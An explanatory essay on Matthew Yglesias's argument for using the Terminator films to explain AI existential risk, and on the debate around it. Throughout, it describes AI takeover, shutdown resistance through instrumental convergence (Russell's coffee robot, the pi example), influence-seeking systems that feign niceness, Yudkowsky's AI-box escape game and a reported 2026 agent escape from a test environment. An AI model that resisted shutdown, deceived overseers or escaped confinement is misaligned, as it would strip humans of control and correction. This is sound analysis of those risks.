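# Matthew Yglesias's "The case for Terminator analogies" and the dispute over explaining AI risk through film

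## The films, the podcast and the post behind the essay

The American journalist Matthew Yglesias published the essay *The case for Terminator analogies* on 12 April 2022 in Slow Boring, his newsletter about politics and public policy. He argues that Skynet, the military AI in the Terminator films, is a decent way to introduce people to the danger that advanced AI might turn on humanity. He thinks people who want the public to understand that danger should use the films, as long as they make clear that they mean Skynet and not the androids with shotguns.

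Comparing the danger from advanced AI to the one in the Terminator films had few supporters at the time. Many of the people who worried most about AI disliked the comparison because they thought it made them look silly or gave a false picture of the problem. AI researchers who thought the worry was misplaced also disliked it, because they thought the films had frightened people for nothing.

Yglesias was an outsider to the subject. He had co-founded the news site Vox in 2014, left in November 2020 to start the newsletter, and wrote mostly about American politics and economics. He had seen the Terminator films dozens of times, but admitted in the essay that he "kinda skimmed" *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI.

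### Skynet and the androids

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. The survivors fight back, and by 2029 Skynet is close to losing. It sends an android (Arnold Schwarzenegger) back to Los Angeles in 1984 to kill a waitress, Sarah Connor, before she can give birth to the future leader of the resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. The hunt takes up most of the film's 107 minutes. The audience learns how the war began only from what Reese tells Sarah while they hide in a parking garage. As Yglesias quotes it, the speech is about eighty words long.

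*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) repeats the pattern with a more advanced android. Skynet sends it to kill Sarah's son John as a boy, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed android, again played by Schwarzenegger, to guard him. This time Sarah and John also try to prevent Skynet's creation, and they help blow up the laboratory whose research would have led to it. As in the first film, a character recounts how the war began. Here the friendly android does so in a short exchange about a computer system that learns too fast and operators who panic. Apart from that exchange and Sarah's nightmare about the bombs, the film is mostly chases and fights.

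Two people can agree that AI risk is or isn't "like Terminator" and have different films in mind. Someone who has only seen clips will think of a very strong man in a leather jacket. Yglesias means the nuclear strike, which happens almost entirely offscreen, and he concedes that anyone who takes him to mean the man in the jacket will "understandably think I'm an idiot".

### The worry itself

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Yglesias wanted to explain the worry of people who think AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover.

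The worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. It is not about AI that does one job, such as AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind that could beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else.

Alignment is the question of whether such a system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or humanity at large, intend. A misaligned system can be working properly and bear no one any malice. According to Nautilus' *Superintelligent, amoral, and out of control*, any near-term attempt to give an AI human values would produce only a flawed copy of them. The flaws might be mostly harmless in a weak system, but they matter more in a more intelligent one because it can change more of the world. The article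 also warns that some developers will not try to copy human values at all, because their aim will be to win wars or make money.

A misaligned AI system that was capable enough could cause an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, likens this outcome to the Terminator films "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the related term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts their definition, includes both extermination, which Skynet attempts in the films, and futures in which people survive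 but no longer matter to how things are run.

None of this explains why a machine would seek control that nobody told it to seek. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It is indifferent to people. But it could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them. Being turned off would end its calculations, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to resist a change of goal, since a later version with a different goal would stop working on pi. A goal involving chess or malaria would give the system nearly the same reasons.

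The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out a version of this in 2008, starting from microeconomics. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued that any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve its own efficiency, protect its goal from alteration, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these drives in, because they follow from the assumption that the system pursues its goal rationally. For almost any goal, for example, being shut down would prevent further progress. Bostrom later restated the reasoning as a general thesis. In a passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), he wrote that even agents indifferent to their own existence would usually "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals are largely independent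 of each other. A brilliant system could therefore have a trivial goal and would still seek resources such as computers to pursue it.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. Even if power would be useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, let alone that they would pursue it so far that humanity ended up permanently disempowered. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs this last and strongest claim. Most people want money at some point in their lives, for example, but very few try to take over a country.

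Staying switched on helps a system compute the digits of pi, but if the system also gives weight to what people prefer, it has a reason not to stay on against their wishes, and that reason may be the stronger one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) uses this point to argue that "the agent will try to survive" does not follow from "survival helps with a goal". The inference requires a further assumption, either that the system places no value on human welfare or that its other goals could outweigh even a catastrophe. That is a substantive assumption about how training turns out, and the pi example makes it implicitly by giving the system a single goal.

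In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) formalizes the thesis using decision theory. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubts that it predicts very much, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds the thesis more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Skynet, which already controls a nuclear arsenal, is closer to that case than most real software is.

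### From the podcast to the essay

On 12 March 2021 Yglesias, who still hosted the Vox podcast *The Weeds*, interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper about AI risk. Her 2018 Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, had explained the risk in nine questions, including how AI systems find solutions their designers did not expect and whether they might one day design better versions of themselves. Yglesias told her that *Terminator 2* had been his favorite movie as a kid, played a clip from it, and asked whether the idea of an AI getting out of control and threatening humanity was "for real".

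Her answer, in the transcript that skluug later quoted, began: "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator." She said that science fiction had damaged the work on AI risk. People had in mind robots that come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone, plus a time traveler, and they naturally concluded that the whole subject was ridiculous. (She went on to suggest a cigarette company as a better comparison.)

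In the clip Yglesias had played, the friendly android explains how Skynet starts the war. He had asked about the computer, but much of Piper's reply was about the robots. Her worry about what listeners would picture was reasonable, and her answer doesn't depend on what the clip contained. But she and Yglesias were talking about different parts of the same film, as people do in much of the later argument.

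Almost a year later, on 8 March 2022, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) took up the exchange in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, first published on the blog Infinite Clout. Skluug claimed "zero relevant expertise" and stressed that Piper was only a convenient example of a habit common among people who explain AI risk to the public. In her place, skluug would have told Yglesias roughly that yes, it might really happen, but without the time travel. On skluug's account, both the films' premise and the actual concern are that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals.

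The post then went up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement concerned with how to do the most good with money and careers, where many readers already cared about AI risk. It drew more attention than skluug had expected. In *followup on terminator*, skluug called this "a little scary", admitted to not being very confident in the thesis, and accepted several of the criticisms. One was that "AI risk" was too broad a label, since it also covers biased algorithms, which nobody would compare to Skynet. Skluug had meant only existential risk from misaligned AI and agreed that the post should have said so.

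Most of the recorded debate about the Terminator comparison comes from that discussion. The commenters were answering skluug, so their objections apply to Yglesias only where he makes the same claim, which he does not always do. For instance, he tells his readers at some length to set the androids aside, while skluug conceded in the follow-up that the original post had failed to address the prominence of killer robots in the films.

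Yglesias's essay followed five weeks after the post. He recalled that Piper's reaction to the comparison had been "very negative", and said that the general dislike of it among people who feared AI had long bothered him. He returned to the subject after a student who wanted a career in AI safety complained that most of his peers, clever people at a top school, gave it no thought, and that Yglesias, who writes opinions for a living, ought to help. Yglesias replied that he thought the issue serious but struggled to find anything to write about it. He found an angle in skluug's post, which he credited, noting that it had started from his own interview with Piper. He was less sure that the student was right about the need, and wrote that it was "not obvious to me" whether it matters that the mass public understands AI risk.

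Two weeks before Yglesias's essay appeared, a French program had beaten eight world champions at bridge. In the week before the essay, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Google released PaLM, a large language model. Yglesias took these as signs of rapid progress and called PaLM a clear step toward more general abilities, though he could not think of a practical application for it. ChatGPT would not be released for more than seven months. Few of his readers had likely talked to a language model, and for many of them a film probably provided their most vivid idea of a thinking machine.

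"Just for fun", Yglesias asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to write an essay on how well *The Terminator* depicts the risk from AGI, and he reported that the result matched his view. A Slow Boring reader then made much the same request, adding the second film, and got an essay whose conclusion was that the films were no basis for judging the risk.

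## Yglesias's case for the comparison

GPT-3 produced essays on both sides, so neither is evidence about the films. Yglesias's own reasons for the Terminator comparison are more interesting, though some are better than others.

### Skynet as an introduction

In his Slow Boring essay, Yglesias uses only a small part of the films' story, in which people build a machine to defend them, it learns faster than they can follow, and it turns on them. An analogy can reasonably draw on one part of a story, just as comparing a bank run to a stampede refers only to the panicked rush. But the listener has to pick out the same part, and by Yglesias's own account most casual viewers remember the android instead.

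This complicates his next point, that the films reach people whom books don't. He grants that neither film treats the subject as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does, but points out that most people will never read it. Yet most of the films' very broad audience mostly remembers the androids, and the people who remember why Skynet attacked are mainly fans like Yglesias. So the films give a typical stranger a familiar name and a vague memory of machines nearly wiping out humanity, and whoever is explaining AI risk has to supply the rest. This still seems useful, since correcting a picture is easier than starting without one, but the benefit is smaller than the films' popularity might suggest.

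Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, doubted that speakers have much control over which parts of a comparison their audience takes in. He was not discussing Yglesias, but the ten comparisons he collected from people who talk about AI risk included skluug's line that AI risk is like Terminator, along with others involving such things as aliens, octopuses and engineered viruses. Barnett thought such comparisons often "plant a detailed-yet-false picture in the audience's mind", whatever the speaker intends. He objected mainly to comparisons used as arguments, as though the likeness itself made the danger more probable, and less to those that explain an unfamiliar idea.

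Yglesias does fairly well by that standard. He calls Skynet a "decent introduction" and doesn't treat the films as a reason to expect a catastrophe. When he considers whether such a machine is plausible, he discusses the history of rapid progress in computing and the AI news of the previous few weeks.

### The argument from annoyance

Yglesias writes that "it's always good to know your enemy", meaning the AI researchers who think it irrational to worry about misaligned AGI. These researchers tend to regard the Terminator films as a big problem, and he cites a BBC article in which several complain about the fears that such films create. He concludes that the annoyance of "complacent" researchers is "good evidence" that the researchers who do worry should embrace the films to engage the public.

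If researchers keep meeting people whom the films have frightened, the films are probably good at frightening people. But the researchers would complain just as much if the films had frightened people about the wrong thing, so their complaints don't show that people fear the right one. The BBC article compares the films to *Jaws*, which scared many swimmers but would do little to make them take rip currents seriously. Similarly, someone who has learned from *The Terminator* to fear armed androids may feel safe because they don't see any.

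The inference is weaker because the worried researchers were annoyed too, as Yglesias knew. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, told the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that "all of us on all sides of this issue are annoyed" with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article, in a passage that skluug quotes. If the complacent researchers' annoyance counts in favor of the films, it is hard to see why the worried researchers' annoyance shouldn't count against them.

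Yglesias adds that the films annoy technical people by getting wrong how a misaligned AGI would hurt anyone, but that they "correctly illustrate" the public policy dilemma for everybody else. He is claiming that the films are accurate about something important. If he is right, worried researchers have a much better reason to use them than to irritate their opponents.

### Sabotage, bans and treaties

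Yglesias considers Sarah Connor's attack on the laboratory naive. He finds *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) merely okay overall, but he likes that it reveals her efforts only delayed Skynet.

Yglesias attributes the delay to military rivalry. The American military is large and rich, and it competes with those of Russia and China. Saboteurs could set back one of its projects, but it would not give up the work, partly because its rivals would not give up theirs. He thinks a law against AI research would fail for the same reason, since it would mean "passing the baton to China".

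He then compares the films with Isaac Asimov's robot stories and William Gibson's Sprawl novels. Asimov's robots have laws built into their brains that stop them from harming people. Yglesias doubts that a country in an arms race would accept such laws, because it would want AI that could help it kill its enemies before their AI killed its own people. In Gibson's novels, a force called the Turing Police enforces a rule against creating AGI. Yglesias asks how anyone would set this up in practice, and says that adopting the rule would be "unilateral disarmament" for the United States. He concludes that somebody has to "solve the technical problem of creating a safe, superintelligent AGI" to avert the apocalypse.

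Much of this comes from Yglesias and not from the films. In the scene he quotes from *Terminator 2*, John Connor asks why Skynet would attack Russia, since the Russians are "our friends now". The android explains that Skynet wants the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies in America. The scene includes a funding bill and a defense contractor, but nobody mentions an arms race or China. The lesson about sabotage comes from the third film, which is less famous than the first two. Someone who has seen only those two could easily think that blowing up the laboratory worked. So the films seem a less reliable guide to the policy dilemma than Yglesias suggests, even if he is right about the dilemma.

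In his reasoning about the dilemma, he also overlooks the possibility of a ban that the rivals accept as well. He rules out sabotage and a ban by one country, then goes straight to a technical solution.

Two Slow Boring readers suggested in the comments that treaties could limit AI. One thought Gibson had the right idea, recalling that in Gibson's novels an international treaty sets hard limits on advanced AI, much as real treaties limit nuclear proliferation, and a Swiss-based "Turing Registry" enforces it. "Instead of trying to create a superhuman AI that's safe, ban superhuman AI", the reader wrote, adding that secrets are hard to keep these days. The other asked how Yglesias's technical plan could work if China and Russia were also pursuing AI, and suggested something like the arms control treaties, which the reader said had "worked pretty well for a while" until certain leaders decided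 that breaking them didn't matter. A third commenter expected some state to build autonomous weapons regardless of any agreement.

The question about China and Russia is a good one because rivalry is a problem for Yglesias's solution too. A safe American system would not by itself stop a careless rival from building a dangerous one. Yglesias partly anticipates this when he writes that safe systems should be able to "preempt dangerous misaligned ones", but he doesn't explain what that would involve. If it means an American AI that can shut down other countries' AI programs, those countries would have a strong reason to develop AI faster.

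Supporters of a pause in AI development have since answered the charge of unilateral disarmament. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause gets exasperated with an opponent who keeps assuming that one country would stop alone. The supporter quotes the activist group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign, but admits that China might refuse, or sign and then secretly cheat. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) design such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and restricted dangerous research, and people would keep the safe applications they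 already have.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, also proposed agreed limits, under which AI labs would decide together how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before it passed each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment. OpenAI said it did so "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind.

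This is Yglesias's argument about passing the baton, applied to companies instead of countries. OpenAI agrees with him that restraint puts anyone who tries it alone at a disadvantage. But like his commenters, it concludes that competitors should make a binding commitment to restraint together.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* leaves most of Yglesias's question about how to set up such a thing unanswered. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The proposal is also addressed to labs, whereas Yglesias was worried about armies, and Altman and Brockman write in the same statement that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems".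 OpenAI had made a separate appeal for international standards, with the United States in the lead, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that September.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Then in Shenzhen, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents have more or less promised to avoid what happens in *Terminator 2*, where the android recalls that "human decisions are removed from strategic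 defense" shortly before Skynet attacks, but they have not promised to limit how capable their systems become.

Yglesias's argument against a ban by one country still looks sound. His further claim that only a technical solution is left looks too strong, since a treaty was an option in 2022 and the main rivals are now at least discussing the subject. He may also have been wrong to treat limits and research as alternatives. Under OpenAI's proposal, a lab can't pass a limit until it has adequate safeguards, so somebody still has to work out how to make the systems safe, and the limits would give them more time to do it.

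### Small talk with a stranger

Yglesias ends his case with a sample conversation in which a stranger asks an AI safety researcher what he does for a living. When the researcher explains that his team tries to keep highly intelligent future computers from pursuing goals that would destroy humanity, the stranger asks, "Like the Terminator?"

"Basically!" the researcher answers, but he then qualifies this. He is worried that a system like Skynet, whose job is to plan the country's defense, will decide that humanity is the real threat, not that androids will wander the streets with shotguns. The stranger says this sounds weird and asks whether it is for real. The researcher agrees that it is weird but says the films were pointing to a serious issue. He adds that Sarah Connor's plan wouldn't work, because "you can't kill every computer scientist in the world". He says people need to build safe,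 powerful systems that can head off the dangerous ones, and he finishes by recommending Bostrom's book.

The stranger asks "Is that for real?", the same question Yglesias had put to Piper, and the researcher answers much as skluug would have. He accepts the comparison and immediately corrects it, so the stranger can keep the idea he already had and drop only the androids. Yglesias thinks the exchange also separates this worry from other concerns about AI, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. That seems right, since the researcher talks about the destruction of humanity from the start.

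Some of the conversation would sound odd at a party, especially the remark about killing computer scientists. The researcher also recommends *Superintelligence* as a good introduction "for a broad audience", though Yglesias has just said that most people won't read it. A more serious weakness is that the researcher never explains how an AI would get the power to do so much harm. In the films Skynet has nuclear missiles, so a sensible listener might wonder why the military doesn't just keep AI away from them. One Slow Boring reader proposed that in the comments. skluug had anticipated the question and sketched a longer version of the conversation, in which the listener asks why we don't simply withhold the launch codes and the researcher replies that an AI could take over in many other ways.

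In Yglesias's script, the stranger mentions the Terminator and the researcher only agrees. This approach is milder than the one in the rest of the essay, where Yglesias recommends "embracing the Terminator analogy as a broadly accessible entry point", and closer to what skluug later came to believe.

In March 2022, skluug wrote that a great way to convey that AI risk matters is to tell people it is like the famous movie in which humanity almost dies out. In the comments, skluug allowed that some people would roll their eyes at this, and that the best approach was "probably somewhere in the middle" and depended on the audience. In a February 2024 reply to Barnett, skluug described the original point more modestly. It was less that people should volunteer the comparison than that listeners will notice it on their own, "because it's incredibly obvious", and that contradicting them makes no sense.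 Skluug also rejected the word "analogy", because most of the comparisons on Barnett's list liken AI to something else that is hard to understand or control, whereas Terminator is "just literally about an AI going rogue".

Skluug's later position is easier to defend than Yglesias's because it requires only that a flat denial would confuse someone who can see the resemblance. The films don't have to be good teaching material, and it doesn't matter what annoys complacent researchers. But calling the films a literal portrayal of the danger could reasonably lead someone to suppose that the androids are part of it, whereas people who hear AI compared to a chimpanzee don't expect a physical likeness. So a person who agrees that the films resemble the danger still has to add the correction about androids, as Yglesias's researcher does.

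Because Yglesias isn't sure that public understanding of AI risk matters, he recommends the comparison, and making more films on the theme, only to the extent that it does. This doubt fits his view that the solution is technical. If a fairly small number of researchers have to solve the problem, most filmgoers' opinions may not matter much, except perhaps when the researchers need public money. The commenters who wanted a treaty disagreed with him about the solution. Governments would probably need their voters' support to sign a treaty and keep to it, so if the commenters were right, Yglesias had a better reason to explain the problem to the public than he claimed.

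### His later writing

In a later column, *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) objected to dividing people into "doomers" and "optimists". He thought most of the so-called optimists simply don't believe that superintelligence is coming. This describes the "complacent" researchers of 2022 more exactly, and it suggests that a vivid picture of Skynet wouldn't do much to persuade them. He opened his discussion of superintelligence with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", so he was evidently still thinking about rivalry between states.

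He has also become less sure what to tell his readers. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, quotes a February 2026 column in which Yglesias complained that AI progress was giving him writer's block. He couldn't tell whether an idea for a column on recruiting better police officers was timely or whether the future held "total loss of explicit human control". In September 2026 a reader told him that only an international agreement to slow AI down could prevent a race between companies and nations, and asked whether a slowdown would wreck the economy. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered the economic question and expressly set aside the governance question.

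*Why A.I. might kill us* (Yglesias, 2026), published in January, is the column that bears most directly on Skynet. It answers a reader, Alexander McCoy, who wrote that the only straight explanation he could find for why AI might be an existential risk was that militaries would put it in charge of nuclear weapons. He thought this seemed easy to avoid: "just don't give the AI nukes". McCoy didn't mention the films, but he was describing the Skynet scenario, and he found it unconvincing for the reason skluug had foreseen. Yglesias began his answer with chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants. He wrote that humans have pushed all three toward extinction for their own reasons, mostly without malice, and that the animals, though clever, could not fight back effectively.

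## Whether Skynet is a fair picture of the danger

In his answer to McCoy, Yglesias uses the example of chimpanzees, which are in trouble mostly without anyone hating them. Many people who worry about AI think the Terminator films get this wrong. In their view, Skynet hates humanity and a real AI wouldn't, so the comparison misleads people.

### Whether Skynet hates anyone

Yudkowsky and Sam Harris made this objection in their 2018 podcast. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018), Harris wants to "close the door" on the "cartoon fear" that AIs will become spontaneously malicious and send armies of robots to attack us. He allows that some path might lead to such armies but says that isn't the concern. Yudkowsky agrees, saying that nobody sane on his side expects computer chips to break the laws of physics and start wanting to harm people for its own sake.

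Earlier in the conversation, he illustrates what he does expect with a system that wants only to make paperclips. It has no urge to deceive anyone, but it has a reason to seem nice because people will give it more resources if they think it is. He compares it to a con man who doesn't enjoy deceiving people and just wants their money.

This is a fair account of what people who worry about AI believe. Whether it counts against the films depends on why Skynet attacks, and the reason differs between the first two films.

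In *The Terminator*, Reese says that the military trusted its new defense computers "to run it all". Skynet then "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and decided "in a microsecond" to exterminate them. Nobody in this version tries to switch it off first. In *Terminator 2*, the friendly android explains that Skynet was learning very fast and became self-aware. Its operators panicked and tried to "pull the plug", and Skynet launched its missiles in response.

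Neither speech mentions hatred. skluug reads both as cases of instrumental convergence, in which Skynet kills people because they could get in its way. skluug also suggests that critics may be confusing the films with *The Matrix*, where a machine gives an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague.

Yglesias reads the first film a little differently, writing in his Slow Boring essay that Skynet has "been given some kind of instruction to eliminate threats" and then decides that everyone is a threat. That would be a simple form of misalignment, since the system does what its makers asked in a way they never meant. The instruction is Yglesias's guess, though a natural one about a defense computer. Reese never mentions an instruction, and he is only repeating what other people say about how the war began. Yglesias is closer to skluug on the second film, where "the humans really are a threat"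 and Skynet fights back because it can't achieve its goals if it's dead.

The BBC's *How 1984’s The Terminator predicted our AI fears*, an essay for the first film's fortieth anniversary, argues that the 1984 and 1991 films give contradictory accounts of Skynet. In its reading, the 1984 Skynet overinterprets its programming, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* that follows its orders until the house floods. The 1991 Skynet acts out of self-interest, which the essay says reflects the layperson's mistaken idea of AI as a machine that is too human.

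It is hard to say who is right about the second film, because the android never says what Skynet wanted. In instrumental convergence, an AI seeks survival because it serves a final goal. skluug and Yglesias are right if Skynet wanted to stay on so that it could keep defending the United States, while the BBC essay is right if Skynet simply wanted to live, as an animal does. The dialogue fits both readings. skluug's other example, the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is clearer, because HAL has a mission and thinks the crew will jeopardize it by shutting HAL down.

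The malice objection is weak against Skynet, at least as the characters describe it. But a viewer who concludes from *Terminator 2* that clever machines naturally want to live hasn't misunderstood the film, and Yudkowsky was defending a different idea.

### Robots and a winnable war

Several commenters on skluug's post complained instead that the danger comes from intelligence itself, while the films put it in the robots. One added that avoiding the mistakes people make in the films can't make AI safer. Another estimated that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes of lip service to it.

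Yglesias has a good answer to the objection about robots. The BBC article he criticizes stressed that AI systems were a long way from controlling a body. He calls this a red herring, because the important thing Skynet did was launch a nuclear strike, and a computer can obviously fire a missile.

The war is a bigger problem. In the films, people fight the machines for decades and by 2029 have nearly won. The commenters thought there would be no war against a real superintelligence, because people would lose at once. One imagined everyone dropping dead at the same moment from an undetected poison.

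skluug had already conceded most of this. The films show "a broadly fair fight" in which the machines never do anything particularly clever, presumably because there would be no movie if humans didn't stand a chance. But skluug thought the right conclusion was that the real risk is "worse than Terminator", which is a strange reason for telling people that it isn't like Terminator.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who says the films exaggerate. It is less effective with someone who has learned from them that humanity can lose the first battle and recover. Because the survivors are about to win, the war in the films is an enormous catastrophe but probably not an existential one. The films leave out the outcome that most concerns people worried about AI, in which humanity never recovers.

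Yglesias draws the opposite lesson from the scene with the plug. He says it shows that people have to worry about a dangerous system's design before they build it, because once they are trying to disable it, "that could be the end of the story". The lesson is good and the scene supports it, but in the film the story continues after that point, with a resistance and about three decades of war.

Skynet is also rather open about what it is doing. In the podcast, Harris mentions that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said he would unplug a misbehaving AI or shoot it. Yudkowsky replies that Tyson should ask what he would do if he were shut in a box and held at gunpoint by someone less smart than he is. Tyson wouldn't start by making threats in that position.

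Yudkowsky once tested whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. He played the AI in a text chat, a skeptic played its guard, and Yudkowsky promised to pay the skeptic $10 if the skeptic didn't let him out. The skeptic let him out. A second skeptic, still sure that nothing could persuade him, did the same with $20 at stake. Both had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded them, and two volunteers from a mailing list don't prove much about trained guards. Yudkowsky uses the story to make a more modest point, that people can't foresee everything a smarter opponent might try. One of Yglesias's readers made the same point, writing that an AI bent on destroying humankind would "keep a low profile at first", perhaps by posing as a mild-mannered chess player.

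### Disasters without a Skynet

Some people who fear an AI takeover don't expect a single system to seize control in a day. In 2019 the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews used the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to argue that an AI disaster wouldn't look like the Terminator and would be "creepier".

Christiano's post *What failure looks like* opens by rejecting the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and then describes two other ways things could go wrong.

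One scenario starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. A system trained to lower that number may end up suppressing complaints and giving citizens a false sense of security. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct. Everyone may be getting richer in the meantime, and there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

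The other scenario involves AI systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or for some further goal. Developers search through huge numbers of possible systems and keep those that do well in training. A system that seeks influence will do well, because that is how it gets deployed. If developers then test for niceness, they may favor the influence-seekers that are best at seeming nice. These systems make themselves useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, when they stop cooperating because they have more to gain from the breakdown. Humans might also lose control quietly, as when military leaders "issue an order and find it is ignored".

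In his Vox article, Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people, of the kind a startup founder needs with investors. In a reply that skluug quotes, Christiano said this was a mistake. He counted "controls the military" as a central example of influence, and he thought his second scenario "really is more like Terminator". skluug also complained that Matthews described humans as having built Skynet to slaughter people. In the comments on skluug's post, Matthews admitted he hadn't seen *The Terminator* in a while and promised to be clearer about influence in future.

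So Matthews was right about half of Christiano's post. Crime statistics that improve for the wrong reasons wouldn't remind anyone of Skynet, and someone looking out for a Skynet might miss that kind of failure. The other half, about influence, ends with machines in control of the armed forces, which is roughly where *Terminator 2* begins. Christiano thought it hardly mattered whether there was a literal robot army, since people would be in trouble anyway. He also wrote that if AI improved fast enough, his expectations would "start to look more like the caricature".

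### The researchers who weren't worried

Everyone discussed so far agrees that AI might take over, but they disagree about how. The researchers in BBC News' *Why Terminator*, published in October 2019 as the sixth film came out, mostly thought the public was afraid of the wrong thing. Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". He called AGI unrealistic because AI was still progressing only at very specific skills in controlled settings. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said the field was "very far from super-intelligent AI systems" and that the best systems couldn't even control the body of a mouse. He worried more about people abusing AI, for instance in surveillance and warfare.

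Yglesias accepted the distinction between AI built for one task and AGI, and agreed that a Go program would not declare war. But he pointed out that this leaves open whether AGI is coming. The researchers based their case on the state of the technology in 2019, so it might no longer hold as the technology changes.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, had a better argument that didn't depend on the date. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American a month before the BBC article, they argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply any. Animals want to survive because natural selection favored those that did, and some, including our ancestors, also gained from dominating others. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they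 have no such instincts unless somebody builds them in. Zador and LeCun mention orangutans, which are highly intelligent and live mostly alone. Female orangutans don't seek dominance at all.

This objection would be strong against Skynet if it has a survival instinct, but it is much weaker against instrumental convergence, which doesn't involve instincts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed.

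Russell described a toy model of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot's best plan always includes pressing the button, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the human has a probability *p* of switching it off on the way. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, which carries no penalty, its expected value is 1. Pressing is better whenever *p* is more than zero, even if *p* is one in a million.

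Zador replied that attacking people is usually risky, since they might retaliate or might have built other robots to protect them. This amounts to adding a loss, *c*, for pressing the button, so that the robot attacks only if *c* is less than *p*. LeCun's main reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. In the model, a safeguard is a penalty, *s*, for harming the human, so the robot attacks only if *c* + *s* is less than *p*. Any penalty above 1 prevents the attack.

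LeCun is right that the fix is easy in the toy model, but people have to know what to penalize. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could protect itself without killing anyone, by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. That robot would incur no penalty for harming people, and nobody could stop it. Russell answered that he was trying to avoid that too.

LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing content to maximize clicks several years earlier, as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument, because a large company had given a powerful system the wrong objective and found out only after running it. Both had a point, but Facebook's correction is reassuring only if people would get the same chance with a system that could resist being corrected.

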